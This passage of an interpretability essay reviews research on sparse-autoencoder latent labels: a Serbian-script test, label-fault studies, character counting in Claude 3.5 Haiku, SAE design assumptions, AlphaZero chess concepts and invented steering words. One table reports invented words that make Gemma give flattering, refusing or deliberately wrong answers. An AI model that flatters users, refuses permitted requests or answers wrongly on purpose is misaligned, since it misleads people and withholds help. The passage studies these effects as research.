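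The control also affects what it means to call a feature an object. The pattern for "record" is a real object of study, but it may be a regularity in English text that the network merely passes on. Showing that a feature exists independently of the researcher therefore doesn't show that the network learned anything. To claim that a concept was learned, a researcher needs a comparison with an untrained network or other evidence that training made the difference. Li and colleagues made this comparison for Othello and found that their non-linear probes did far worse on an untrained network.

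If an unrestricted map can make every algorithm for a task match the same network perfectly, a perfect match does not rule out any of them. The algorithm is then entirely a transitive object, which the researcher brought to the network and would have "found" in any other network that solved the task.

The evidence for the Golden Gate Bridge latent is stronger than its label's score alone would suggest, because the latent responded to the bridge in several languages and in pictures. The random Pythia latents responded mostly to particular tokens. The texts and pictures of the bridge have few or no tokens in common, so random weights would be very unlikely to map them all to the same direction.

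## Serbian text as a test of labels

Templeton and colleagues checked the Golden Gate Bridge latent in several languages, but most latents are never checked this way. A label such as "airport" doesn't specify a language, so a reader would expect the latent to respond to airports in any language the network understands.

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested this expectation with Serbian, which people write in two alphabets. "Aerodrom" and "аеродром" are the same word for "airport", and a fixed rule converts either spelling into the other without losing anything. A researcher can therefore change a sentence's script without changing its language, wording or meaning.

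### Overlap between versions of a sentence

Karne took 300 sentences from a collection of professional translations and used each in English, Russian, Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin. Each version also had a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length, which made 3,600 texts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote and translated the paraphrases. Native speakers then corrected 4% of the English ones, 9% of the Russian and 29% of the Serbian.

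Karne used Gemma 3 27B with public SAEs that have 16,384 latents per layer. Karne recorded which latents were active on the last token of each text and measured the overlap between two texts with the *Jaccard index*, the number of latents active on both texts divided by the number active on at least one. If one text activates latents 3, 8, 15, 21 and 40, and another activates 8, 15, 40 and 52, they share three of six latents, so the overlap is 0.5.

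Averaged over all layers, the Latin and Cyrillic versions of a Serbian sentence had an overlap of 0.73. The overlap was 0.63 for an English sentence and its paraphrase, and 0.50 for the Serbian and Russian versions of a sentence, both in Cyrillic. An English sentence and the Russian paraphrase, which differ in script, language and wording, had an overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. Their overlap peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. If two texts each activate 22 latents, about the average at layer 31, an overlap of 0.39 means they share about 12, while 0.13 means they share about 5. Many latents therefore respond to something that stays the same in translation.

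Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, converted Hindi and other languages into Latin letters and found that the converted text activated almost entirely different units, with an overlap usually below 0.3. This seems to contradict the figure of 0.73, but they counted only neurons and latents that strongly favour one language, while Karne counted every active latent. Karne also points out that models rarely see such converted text, whereas Serbs use both alphabets.

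### How often the latents missed

Karne then looked up the latents' labels on Neuronpedia, a public directory that had them for four layers. Karne tested a latent on a given sentence only if it was active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase, and if its label described content, such as a topic, rather than a script or a particular word.

Each pair of a latent and such a sentence is one case. The *miss rate* for another version of the sentences is the share of cases in which the latent is inactive on that version. Suppose an "airport" latent qualifies on six sentences and a "disease" latent on four, making ten cases. If the airport latent is inactive on two of its sentences in Serbian Cyrillic and the disease latent on one, the miss rate is 30%.

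| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Cyrillic ÷ Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 53, the average for the two Serbian scripts was 30.1%, about four times the rate for English paraphrases. One latent labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. Some latents showed the reverse pattern, including one labelled "diseases and conditions" that was inactive only on the Serbian Latin version.

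Karne acknowledges that the selection of latents inflates the fourfold gap. The latents were chosen because they were active on the English original, and the English paraphrase rewords that sentence, so they were more likely to be active on the paraphrase than on text in another language. Karne therefore treats the gap between languages as an upper bound. At layer 53, the Serbian rate was only about twice as high as the rate for Russian, where the latents had a similar advantage.

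The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem, because neither script was used in the selection. The difference is smaller but more convincing. At layer 16 it could be due to chance, but it grew with depth, and smaller Gemma models showed the same trend.

Karne suggests that the latents work best on the forms of text that the network saw most in training. In Common Crawl, a large archive of web text, about 40–45% of pages are in English, 6–7% in Russian and less than 0.3% in Serbian. Serbian websites also use Latin script more than Cyrillic. The order of the miss rates fits this explanation, but Karne didn't test it by changing the training data.

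### What a miss leaves open

A latent can fail to activate on a sentence even when the network represents the sentence's meaning. The SAE sets a latent to zero if it falls below a threshold. At layer 31, the typical active latent was at 1.67 times its threshold, so a drop of just over 40% would turn it off. Karne also checked only the last token, so a latent that was active on "skier" but not at the end of the sentence would count as a miss.

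A different latent may also have fired in place of the expected one. Karne suggests that a more general latent might fire when the network's representation of the meaning is less certain, and absorption could have a similar effect. The miss would then be a gap in the dictionary, as it was for "short".

The gap between the scripts stayed nearly the same when Karne put back the latents whose labels described spelling or a language. Labels by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite also gave almost the same result as those by Claude Sonnet 4.5, with ratios of 1.36 and 1.35 at layer 53. The latents themselves therefore respond unevenly to the scripts, and the only problem with the labels is that they don't mention this.

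### Faults in the dictionary and faults in the label

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool for deciding whether the dictionary or the labelling model caused a bad explanation. They tried it on all 16,384 latents of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. For each latent, the tool shows 20 texts that activate it, three labels by different language models and the labels' scores. Three experts used it to sort the latents into five categories.

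| Category | What it means | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-explained | The labels describe what the texts share | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Incoherent splitting | Dictionary fault: two latents divide one concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |
| Noisy activation | Dictionary fault: the texts have no coherent pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Missed syntax | Label fault: the labels omit a shared word part or other surface pattern | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
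| Missed context | Label fault: the labels omit a shared topic, field or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |

In one case of incoherent splitting, one latent was active on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another was active only on "state". Each label looked accurate on its own, and an expert noticed the odd boundary only by comparing the two latents.

All three experts found far more faults in the dictionary than in the labels. If they are right, better instructions for the labelling model would fix only a small part of the problem, and researchers would have to retrain the SAE to fix the rest.

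But the totals are less reliable than they look, because each expert assigned only about 100 latents to a final category by hand, in a session of about two hours, and a classifier extended these judgements to the other 16,000 or so. Kim and colleagues compared the results with a more careful set of judgements on 233 latents, using a score that weights categories equally and has a maximum of 1. The experts' own judgements scored between 0.60 and 0.65, while the classifier's scored between 0.23 and 0.29. Combining all three experts gave 0.62 overall, compared with 0.36 for fixed rules based on the labels' scores. Those rules counted 58% of the noisy latents as well-explained.

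A judgement of "noisy activation" also depends on what the person can recognise. If an expert sees no pattern in 20 texts, there may be none, or there may be one they haven't learned to see. One expert at first found few texts that fitted the label "missing", then accepted the label after noticing phrases such as "citation omitted". Kim and colleagues suspect that reading the labels first had influenced this expert.

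The "Olympic athletes" latent shows a gap in the categories. If its 20 texts were all in English, an expert would probably call it well-explained, because the label would fit them all.

### Language models that judge each other's labels

Kim and colleagues built their tool because they worry that automated labelling is circular, because the models that write and score a label can make the same mistake without anyone noticing. Agreement between several models doesn't rule this out, since they may share the same biases.

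Their own study partly shares this problem. Llama 3.1 70B wrote one of the three labels for each latent and also scored all three. Claude Opus 4.8 helped produce the more careful judgements, and the researcher who made the final decisions read its reasons first. Karne also used a Claude model to decide which labels described content, although the results without this filter suggest it made little difference.

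The scores are also unstable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored the same latents repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. For one common score on Pythia 160M, the random choice of example texts accounted for 59% of the variation, and the design of the SAE for less than 7%. On most of the paper's measures, the ten best-scoring latents in one random draw overlapped with the ten best in another no more than expected by chance. The average score hardly changed, which hid the problem. Scores this unstable can't be a good guide to individual latents, though stable scores could also be wrong.

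Using human explanations as the standard doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) examines a system that seemed to match experts' published accounts of how parts of a network work. The paper warns that such systems may remember or guess the published accounts, and that those accounts may be incomplete.

A better check is to test the label on the network under study. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) uses a label to write 12 texts that should activate a latent and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, then runs them all through the network. It considers competing labels, and if several with different meanings do equally well, it reports all of those. A language model still writes the texts, so they may not include any Serbian. Karne's test avoids this weakness because a fixed rule changes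 the script, and the network's activations show whether the latent responds.

### Two readings of a miss

When the "Olympic athletes" latent doesn't activate on the Cyrillic sentence, it may still track Olympic athletes, but unreliably in Serbian, in which case the label overstates its range. Or it may track something narrower that we have no word for and that "Olympic athletes" only approximates. In Williams and colleagues' terms, the two readings assign different contents to the same vehicle.

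Some latents are narrower than their labels. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, describe a latent labelled "belt" that responds to the expression "under someone's belt". Sentences written to fit the label did not reliably activate it. *SAEExplainer* describes a latent that GPT-5 had labelled as verbs ending in "-s". A sentence with "checks", "signs" and "sends" didn't activate it at all, but a list of film titles containing "Hates" activated it strongly. Both mismatches appear within English text.

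A narrower subject can't explain the misses that affect only one Serbian script, because the Latin and Cyrillic versions have exactly the same subject. The latent would have to track a concept that includes the alphabet, such as "Olympic athletes, except in Serbian Cyrillic". That is a strange concept, and the simpler explanation is that the latent tracks the subject less reliably in an unfamiliar script. Similarly, if a smoke alarm works badly in damp air, we say that it detects smoke less reliably there, not that it detects "smoke in dry air".

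Karne's manual check of 60 misses complicates this. The labels at least partly fitted the latents' strongest examples in 92% of cases, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in the missed sentence in only 58%. In the remaining 42%, the latent had been active on English and Russian sentences that didn't contain the concept at all. Karne lists a latent labelled "emergency preparedness" that was active on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. A reader who trusted the label would have expected no activity on that sentence in any language, and so would have been surprised by the latent's activity in English rather than its inactivity in Serbian.

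The first reading therefore seems right for many of the misses where the concept is present, especially those limited to one script. It is wrong for the other two-fifths, where the latent tracks something the label doesn't describe. That something may be broader than the label, since it includes sentences the label would exclude. Karne judged the 60 cases alone and checked only misses, so we don't know how often a latent that responds in all four versions also tracks something its label doesn't describe.

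A researcher could test the first reading by measuring the latent's value before the threshold is applied. If the latent tracks Olympic athletes in Cyrillic but too weakly to become active, Cyrillic sentences about them should still give higher values than similar sentences about other people. If they don't, the latent isn't tracking the concept in that script.

To see how the network uses the latent's direction, the researcher could then intervene by setting the latent in the Cyrillic sentence to its value in the Latin version and asking the model what the sentence is about. If this pushes the answer towards Olympic athletes in both scripts, the later layers use the direction for the same concept in each, which supports the first reading. If it works in English and Serbian Latin but not in Cyrillic, the script is part of what the network uses the direction for, and the second reading is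 better.

A latent that responds to the same thing in several languages may not have the same effect in each, or a clear effect in any. In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found 22 latents in Gemma 2 2B that were regularly active when the model was about to translate, across four combinations of languages. They doubled each latent's value and, separately, set it to zero. Only one latent had the expected effect. In all 23 combinations they went on to test, doubling it improved the translations and setting it to zero made them worse. The other 21 had small or inconsistent effects. In Gemma 3 4B, too, only one of 22 latents had the expected effect.

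## Character counting in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A quantity can take many ordered values, whereas a label such as "Olympic athletes" treats a latent's subject as either present or absent. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, counts the characters in a line of text. They could describe the same activations either as a set of separate latents or as one continuous curve.

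Many emails, scanned articles and court rulings have lines of a fixed width. To continue such a text, a model has to predict where each line ends, although its input doesn't include the lengths of its tokens. In one prompt, the earlier lines imply a limit of 50 characters, and the last line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. The next word should be "aluminum", but adding it and a space would bring the line to 51 characters, so Claude predicts a line break. If the prompt calls for "tin" instead, the line reaches only 46 characters and Claude writes the word. In tests on prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, Claude predicted the correct line breaks with high probability by the third line.

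### Ten latents and a curve

The team started with a crosscoder, which is similar to an SAE but has latents that span several layers. Ten of its 10 million latents tracked the number of characters since the last line break. Each was active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges were wider at higher counts. The ranges overlapped, so two or three latents were usually active at once. Gurnee and colleagues compare these latents to place cells, brain cells that become active when an animal is in a particular place.

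The team then averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. Such a curve is a one-dimensional *manifold*, because a single number fixes a position on it however much it bends. The team could rebuild the curve closely from the ten latents alone, with slight kinks near the latents' decoder columns.

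A linear probe also predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. The counts could still lie on a curve that the probe doesn't detect, just as we can tell which step of a spiral staircase someone is on from how high up they are, without knowing that the staircase turns.

### Why the curve bends

To detect the end of a line, the model's attention heads compare the current character count with the width of earlier lines, which the model represents on a similar curve at each line break. A head transforms the two activations with its weights, multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. If each quantity were just a position on a straight line, the head could only multiply the two, and the product wouldn't show how close the text is to the end of its line. A count of 42 in a 50-character line would give 2,100 with 8 characters left, but a count of 20 in a 110-character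 line would give 2,200 with 90 left.

An attention head can rotate the character count on a circle to align it with the line width. Suppose each character corresponds to 2°, so that a count of 42 is at 84° and a width of 50 is at 100°. A head that rotates every count by 16° aligns these two, and also aligns the count and width of any other line with eight characters left.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do something like this with the real curves. Before a head's weights act, the cosine similarity between the directions for count and width peaks at about 0.25, when the two numbers are equal. Afterwards it peaks at almost 1, when the count is slightly below the width. Another head in the same layer, chosen at random, showed almost no such pattern.

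A circle alone would not be precise enough, because in the example being one character off lowers the cosine only from 1 to 0.9994. A curve in more dimensions can bend more sharply, which keeps neighbouring counts further apart. The model also uses several heads that turn the curve by different amounts. One head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining, but together the heads distinguish the whole range.

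Near the end of the network, the model represents the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. The team calculated such a boundary from average activations and used it to predict line breaks in real text. It scored 0.91, where guessing scores 0.5.

### Changing the count

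In one of two tests of whether Claude uses the curve, the researchers removed the dimensions containing it from an early layer. This had a large effect on Claude's predictions only where the next token was a line break.

The other intervention changed the count in the aluminum prompt. The team subtracted the average activation for the real count and added the average for a different one, at the last two tokens in three early layers. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether Claude broke the line. This test is less extreme than clamping the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its maximum, because the new values come from counts that occur in ordinary text.

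The team also used its account to find a "visual illusion". Some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one also attend to the characters "@@", which serve as a marker in records of code changes. When the team inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length, these heads attended to it, and the insertion disrupted Claude's prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 other character pairs the team tried had only moderate effects, and the few with strong effects mostly seemed related to code. In these cases the network's own representation of the line is wrong, and the researchers' description of the network helps to explain the error.

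### Is the object the latents or the curve?

Gurnee and colleagues say that the latents, the six-dimensional space, the curve and a set of 150 probes (one per count) are all views of "the same underlying object". They chose among these views according to purpose. The latents helped them start the analysis, the six-dimensional space suited interventions, and the curve made it easier to see what the heads do.

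They think the latents may describe the computation correctly but break it into more pieces than necessary, which they call a "complexity tax". The curve reduces this tax, but finding it takes a lot of researchers' time and is only straightforward for a quantity they already know about. They also needed the latents to find it. They first tried using only probes and made little progress, partly because they were probing for quantities that Claude doesn't represent cleanly.

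In Bhaskar's terms, the intransitive object is how Claude's activations change with the count and how its later layers respond. The ten latents and the fitted curve are descriptions of that object. The crosscoder's training produced the ten stretches of the count that the latents cover. The researchers produced the curve by grouping activations by a quantity they had chosen, the character count, then averaging each group and joining the averages. No line has 42.5 characters, so the curve between two neighbouring counts is an idealisation. Both descriptions can still be true, as can descriptions of a modular addition network at different levels, because they largely agree about which activation goes with which count.

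But they are not equally good for every question. A boundary head rotates the whole range of counts together, and nothing in this operation starts at 35 characters or stops at 55. This is evidence against the claim that Claude has ten separate concepts of position in a line.

The division into ten stretches is not arbitrary either, since crosscoders of three different sizes divided the curve in very similar ways. The team calls the division "in some sense *canonical*" and suggests that the start of the line provides a natural anchor. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) had warned that an SAE might cover a curve with more and more latents and leave less room for rarer features. That didn't happen here, although some latents split according to line width. The crosscoders' agreement shows that the activations constrain how a crosscoder divides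 the curve. But crosscoders with the same kind of training objective can also share a bias, as the SAEs that missed "short" did.

Labels for the latents would have been little help, because when the team first looked at texts that activated them, dozens of latents seemed vaguely related to line breaks. Their roles became clear only in tests on specially wrapped text. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, a replication on open models, found that automatic labels often missed what the latents do in counting.

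### The giraffe argument

A comment on an online forum describes a hypothetical network whose latents could be much more misleading. The network draws animals on request. Its early layers turn the request into fifty numbers, such as "furriness" and "size", and its later layers draw the animal from those numbers alone. An SAE trained on the activations in between might find a latent for "giraffe", although no later step uses the concept of a giraffe.

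An example with two numbers and three animals shows why. One possible dictionary has a latent for furriness and one for size, while another has a latent for each animal. Both can rebuild every activation perfectly, but their sparsity penalties differ.

| Animal | Furriness | Size | Penalty with furriness and size latents | Penalty with animal latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbit | 2.4 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
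| Giraffe | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Elephant | 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 2.5 |

The giraffe's column is (0.6, 0.8), so that latent alone, at a value of 2, represents a giraffe. The animal latents always have a lower penalty, so training favours them.

The usual checks would not reveal the problem. The label "giraffe" would predict the latent's activity perfectly. Steering would work too. Replacing a rabbit's activation with 2 units of the giraffe column gives (1.2, 1.6), and the network would draw a giraffe.

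A better test is to set the two numbers to a new combination. If furriness and size are both 2.4, the network should draw something large and furry, like a mammoth, even if nobody has ever asked it for one. The animal dictionary can also describe this activation, most efficiently as 2.72 units of giraffe plus 0.8 of rabbit. That sum is correct, but it explains very poorly how the network draws a mammoth.

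In the same discussion, someone replied that a language model does a huge number of things, only a few of which matter for any one text. Its dictionary has to cover all of them, so it may not have room for latents for a thousand animals and may do better with fifty latents for the variables. This seems right, and it means the argument is strongest where a dictionary has latents to spare. The character-counting latents are a mild example, since a latent for "35 to 55 characters" is a bit like a latent for "giraffe". The team could tell because it also studied the heads that use the count.

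### The theory built into an SAE

The sparsity penalty is only one of the assumptions built into an SAE. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that another, about the shape of concepts, is built into the encoder.

Each latent in a ReLU SAE is active for everything on one side of a flat boundary, because the encoder takes weighted sums. If three activations lie on a line at 10, 50 and 90, no latent can be active only at 50. Its value at 50, before the ReLU, is halfway between its values at 10 and 90, so it can't be positive if neither of those is.

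A straight cut can separate one arc of a circle from the rest. The crosscoder's latents also have flat boundaries, and each could cover a stretch of Claude's count because the curve representing the count bends.

Other designs make other assumptions. The last one in the table, SpaDE, is Hindupur and colleagues' own.

| Design | When a latent is active | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | The activation is on one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary can separate each concept from the others |
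| TopK | The latent is among the k strongest | Concepts differ in angle, and all have the same number of dimensions |
| SpaDE | The activation is close to the latent's prototype, compared with other prototypes | Concepts are separated by distance |

The team tested these assumptions on artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. The ReLU and JumpReLU designs had latents that matched a cluster perfectly, with a score of 1, when a flat boundary could isolate it, but they never scored above 0.5 when none could. SpaDE scored 1 in both cases.

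In another test, five concepts occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a concept's variance only when k was larger than the concept's number of dimensions. Since k is the same for every input, a value that suits one concept can be far too low for another.

SpaDE may confuse concepts that are not separated by distance, and it can split a concept too finely. Hindupur and colleagues don't claim that it is the best design for every purpose.

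In Bhaskar's terms, the design of an SAE is a transitive object, a prior theory built into the instrument. A researcher who downloads a TopK SAE relies on the theory that concepts differ in angle, perhaps without having considered it, whereas Darwin used Malthus's theory of population knowingly. Laboratory balances also have a theory built in, the law of the lever, but we have good independent evidence for that law and know much less about the shapes of concepts in a language model.

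Hindupur and colleagues write that an SAE "determines what can be seen at all", which is true of what one SAE can show but not of what the network contains. An SAE can only return directions, so concluding from its output that concepts are directions would also be the ontic fallacy.

### Other shapes, and whether models use them

By late 2026, there was a good deal of evidence that neural networks represent some concepts in shapes other than straight lines. Barez and colleagues conclude from it that treating concepts as directions is a useful approximation in some settings, not a universal law. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) lists several exceptions. GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent days of the week and months on circles, and an older kind of network represents a token's position in concentric layers.

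SAEs can still reconstruct such shapes, but tend to break them up. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five SAE designs on Llama 3.1 8B. On average, the designs spread each shape over many partly redundant latents instead of a small fixed group. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had some latents for the last digit, active for every tenth year, and others for the decade. Different sets of latents can cover the same curve equally well, which may be one reason SAEs trained with different random seeds learn different latents.

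Bhalla and colleagues want future methods to treat geometric shapes as the basic units of interpretability. Such methods would also build a theory into the instrument, and they admit that their use of the word "manifold" is partly "hope". The counting curve generalises only in part. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar curves in Gemma 2 and Qwen3 models. They found a clean curve for the column number in a table, while indentation in code needed two or three dimensions. They found no orderly curve for the size of a number.

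Where a curve exists, steering along it can work better than steering in a straight line. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B from one day of the week to another. When they steered along the curve, the model's answer moved through the days in order, but when they steered in a straight line, it jumped between days that aren't next to each other. For months, distances between activations had a correlation of 0.89 with differences between the model's answers when measured along the curve, and 0.53 when measured in a straight line.

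But a curve can mislead researchers in the same way as a giraffe latent. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked the same model questions such as "what month is six months after August?" At layer 18, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. Because the model represents August on a circle of months, researchers might wrongly expect it to move six steps around that circle. When the team copied the intermediate result of such questions into ordinary addition problems, the model never answered with a month. It gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, sometimes with an extra 100, so that 14 became 114.

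The two studies are compatible because Wurgaft and colleagues worked at layer 28, after the model has turned the sum back into a month. Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. The model does use circles to add, but they repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, which suits ordinary numbers rather than months. Someone who found only the circle of months would have found a real shape in the network but could still be wrong about how the model adds.

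## AlphaZero's chess concepts and invented words

In the cases so far, researchers had a human word or quantity to work with, such as a month, a character count or a famous bridge. But a chess program that plays better than any person may have concepts that no player has a word for. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, and tried to teach them to grandmasters. The preprint, *Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2023), counted both wholly new ideas and new connections between familiar ones as new concepts.

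### From a preferred move to a direction

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search that follows the suggestions several turns ahead. For each position, the search produces a preferred line of play and a number of inferior ones. Schut and colleagues assumed that a preferred line serves a plan, that the plan rests on a concept, and that the concept is a direction v in the network's activations. At each step they compared the activation on the preferred line, z⁺, with the one on an inferior line, z⁻, and required that

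v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

where the dot stands for multiplying and adding, as before. If the plan was to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality. Among the directions that met all these conditions, they chose the one whose numbers had the smallest total size, ignoring signs.

Suppose z⁺ is larger than z⁻ by 2 in its first number and by 1 in its second, and the preferred line's score under v must be at least 1 higher than the other line's. (Without some margin, a v of all zeros would work.) Both (0.5, 0) and (0, 1) meet this requirement, but the method picks (0.5, 0) because its total size is 0.5 rather than 1. This v uses only the first number, where the two lines differ most.

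The team looked for concepts in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves, because a concept learned late in training is more likely to be unfamiliar. Many of the directions they found were still useless or represented concepts chess players already knew, so the team filtered them twice.

The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. The student was an earlier copy of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than a fifth of the concept's positions. The team trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. It improved more on the test positions than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but it also improved more on random positions, so part of what it learned was probably general chess skill. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

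The second filter tested for novelty. The team ran games by AlphaZero and by grandmasters through AlphaZero's network, then tried to reconstruct each concept's direction from the main directions in each set of activations. They kept a concept only if the reconstruction from AlphaZero's games was always better, which removed a further 27.1%. A concept that passes is rare in the human games, but a grandmaster may still have thought of it.

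### Four grandmasters

The four participants were current or former world champions. Each tried to solve puzzles from three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's best lines for the same puzzles, and then tried new puzzles from the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
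|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

With about four puzzles per concept at each stage, a single move can change a concept's score by 25 percentage points. The study also had no control group. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, although the team divided the puzzles at random. Or the grandmasters may have learned to look for surprising moves in general. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think such experienced players are less susceptible to it. They could have tested it with a second group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions, but they ran this kind of comparison only for the student network. They present the result only as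 a proof of concept.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero instead moves it further along the diagonal to g5. Black attacks it with a pawn, and the bishop retreats to e3. The pawn's advance has weakened Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. Without that advance, the sacrifice would lose. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The score of the grandmaster who studied this concept rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4.

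The researchers describe the concept as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses to achieve "strategic and prophylactic goals", a description that would fit many good chess moves. They admit that it isn't clear exactly what the two examples have in common.

### Naming something before describing it

Kripke's account of naming, discussed earlier with the Golden Gate Bridge, explains how researchers can find a concept they can't describe. Someone can introduce the word "gold" by pointing to some lumps and saying that gold is the substance almost all of them are made of. The sample fixes what the word refers to, so people could talk about gold for thousands of years even though they didn't know that its atoms have 79 protons and were wrong about it in many ways. If one of the lumps was fool's gold, a chemist could later remove it from the sample.

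A name like this suits Bhaskar's distinction well because it needs very little theory. Researchers can use it to refer to an intransitive object before they have done most of the transitive work.

We could try the same with chess and let "K" stand for whatever AlphaZero's plans in the queen-sacrifice puzzles have in common. This could fail because the plans have no single thing in common, as happened with "jade", which turned out to cover two different minerals. It could also fail because they have several things in common. Pointing at a gold ring, for example, doesn't settle whether the speaker means gold, metal or jewellery. Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in explaining what makes a network's representation stand for cats rather than cat-shaped things. The puzzles may share K, but in all of them AlphaZero's move also looks unnatural to a person, so the grandmasters could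 have learned to expect unnatural moves without learning K.

We could instead define K as whatever the direction v measures. This would settle which positions count as K, but K would then name a direction the researchers calculated, much as an index number names a latent in an SAE's dictionary. That direction might combine two of AlphaZero's plans or capture only half of one.

The best evidence that the positions share something is that training the student network on some of them helped it with the others. A researcher could test whether AlphaZero uses what they share by removing v from the activations and seeing whether the program still finds the bishop move. Until someone does this, the name K is provisional, because it may not refer to anything.

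### Teaching a model a new word

The grandmasters learned from examples without needing a word. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, a position paper by Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), argues that people and language models will need new words to communicate about their different concepts. For example, OpenAI researchers called one neuron the "sentiment neuron". A new name, such as "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", would remind people that the network's category may differ from theirs.

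Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested a way to add such words to Gemma 3 4B. They added a token whose embedding, a list of numbers, started as a copy of an unrelated word's embedding, such as that of "accurate". They added "Give me a [new word] answer" to 700 questions and paired them with answers that had some property, such as being one sentence long. Training adjusted only the new embedding, to make these answers more probable than the model's usual ones.

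Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of this gap, bringing Gemma's average down to about two sentences.

The team then asked the model what its new words meant, both by requesting synonyms and by asking 12 open questions, such as what characterised these answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, condensed the replies into a description. The team checked each synonym or description by putting it in the prompt in place of the new word and measuring how much of the same gap it closed, a method they call "plug-in evaluation".

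| Property of the answers | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |

Some synonyms made little sense to people. In an early experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the invented word for one-sentence answers. When the team asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4, although that model had not been trained on the invented word. The team calls such words "machine-only synonyms".

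Plug-in evaluation shows that a description has the same effect as the word, but not that it gives the word's meaning. For example, "lack" shortens answers but doesn't mean "one sentence". The description of the wrong-answer word was an instruction to reply with things like random words or strings of characters. It scored 127% because the resulting answers were even worse than the training answers, which suggests it described something else. A stricter test would also check whether someone with only the description could tell the training answers from ordinary ones.

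### Did training find a concept or make one?

Training created the embedding without changing the rest of the network. Gemma was already disposed to respond to that embedding with short answers, just as Claude was already disposed to respond to the bridge latent's column. So the causal interdependence that Bhaskar described doesn't arise here, though it could if a later model learned from texts that used the word.

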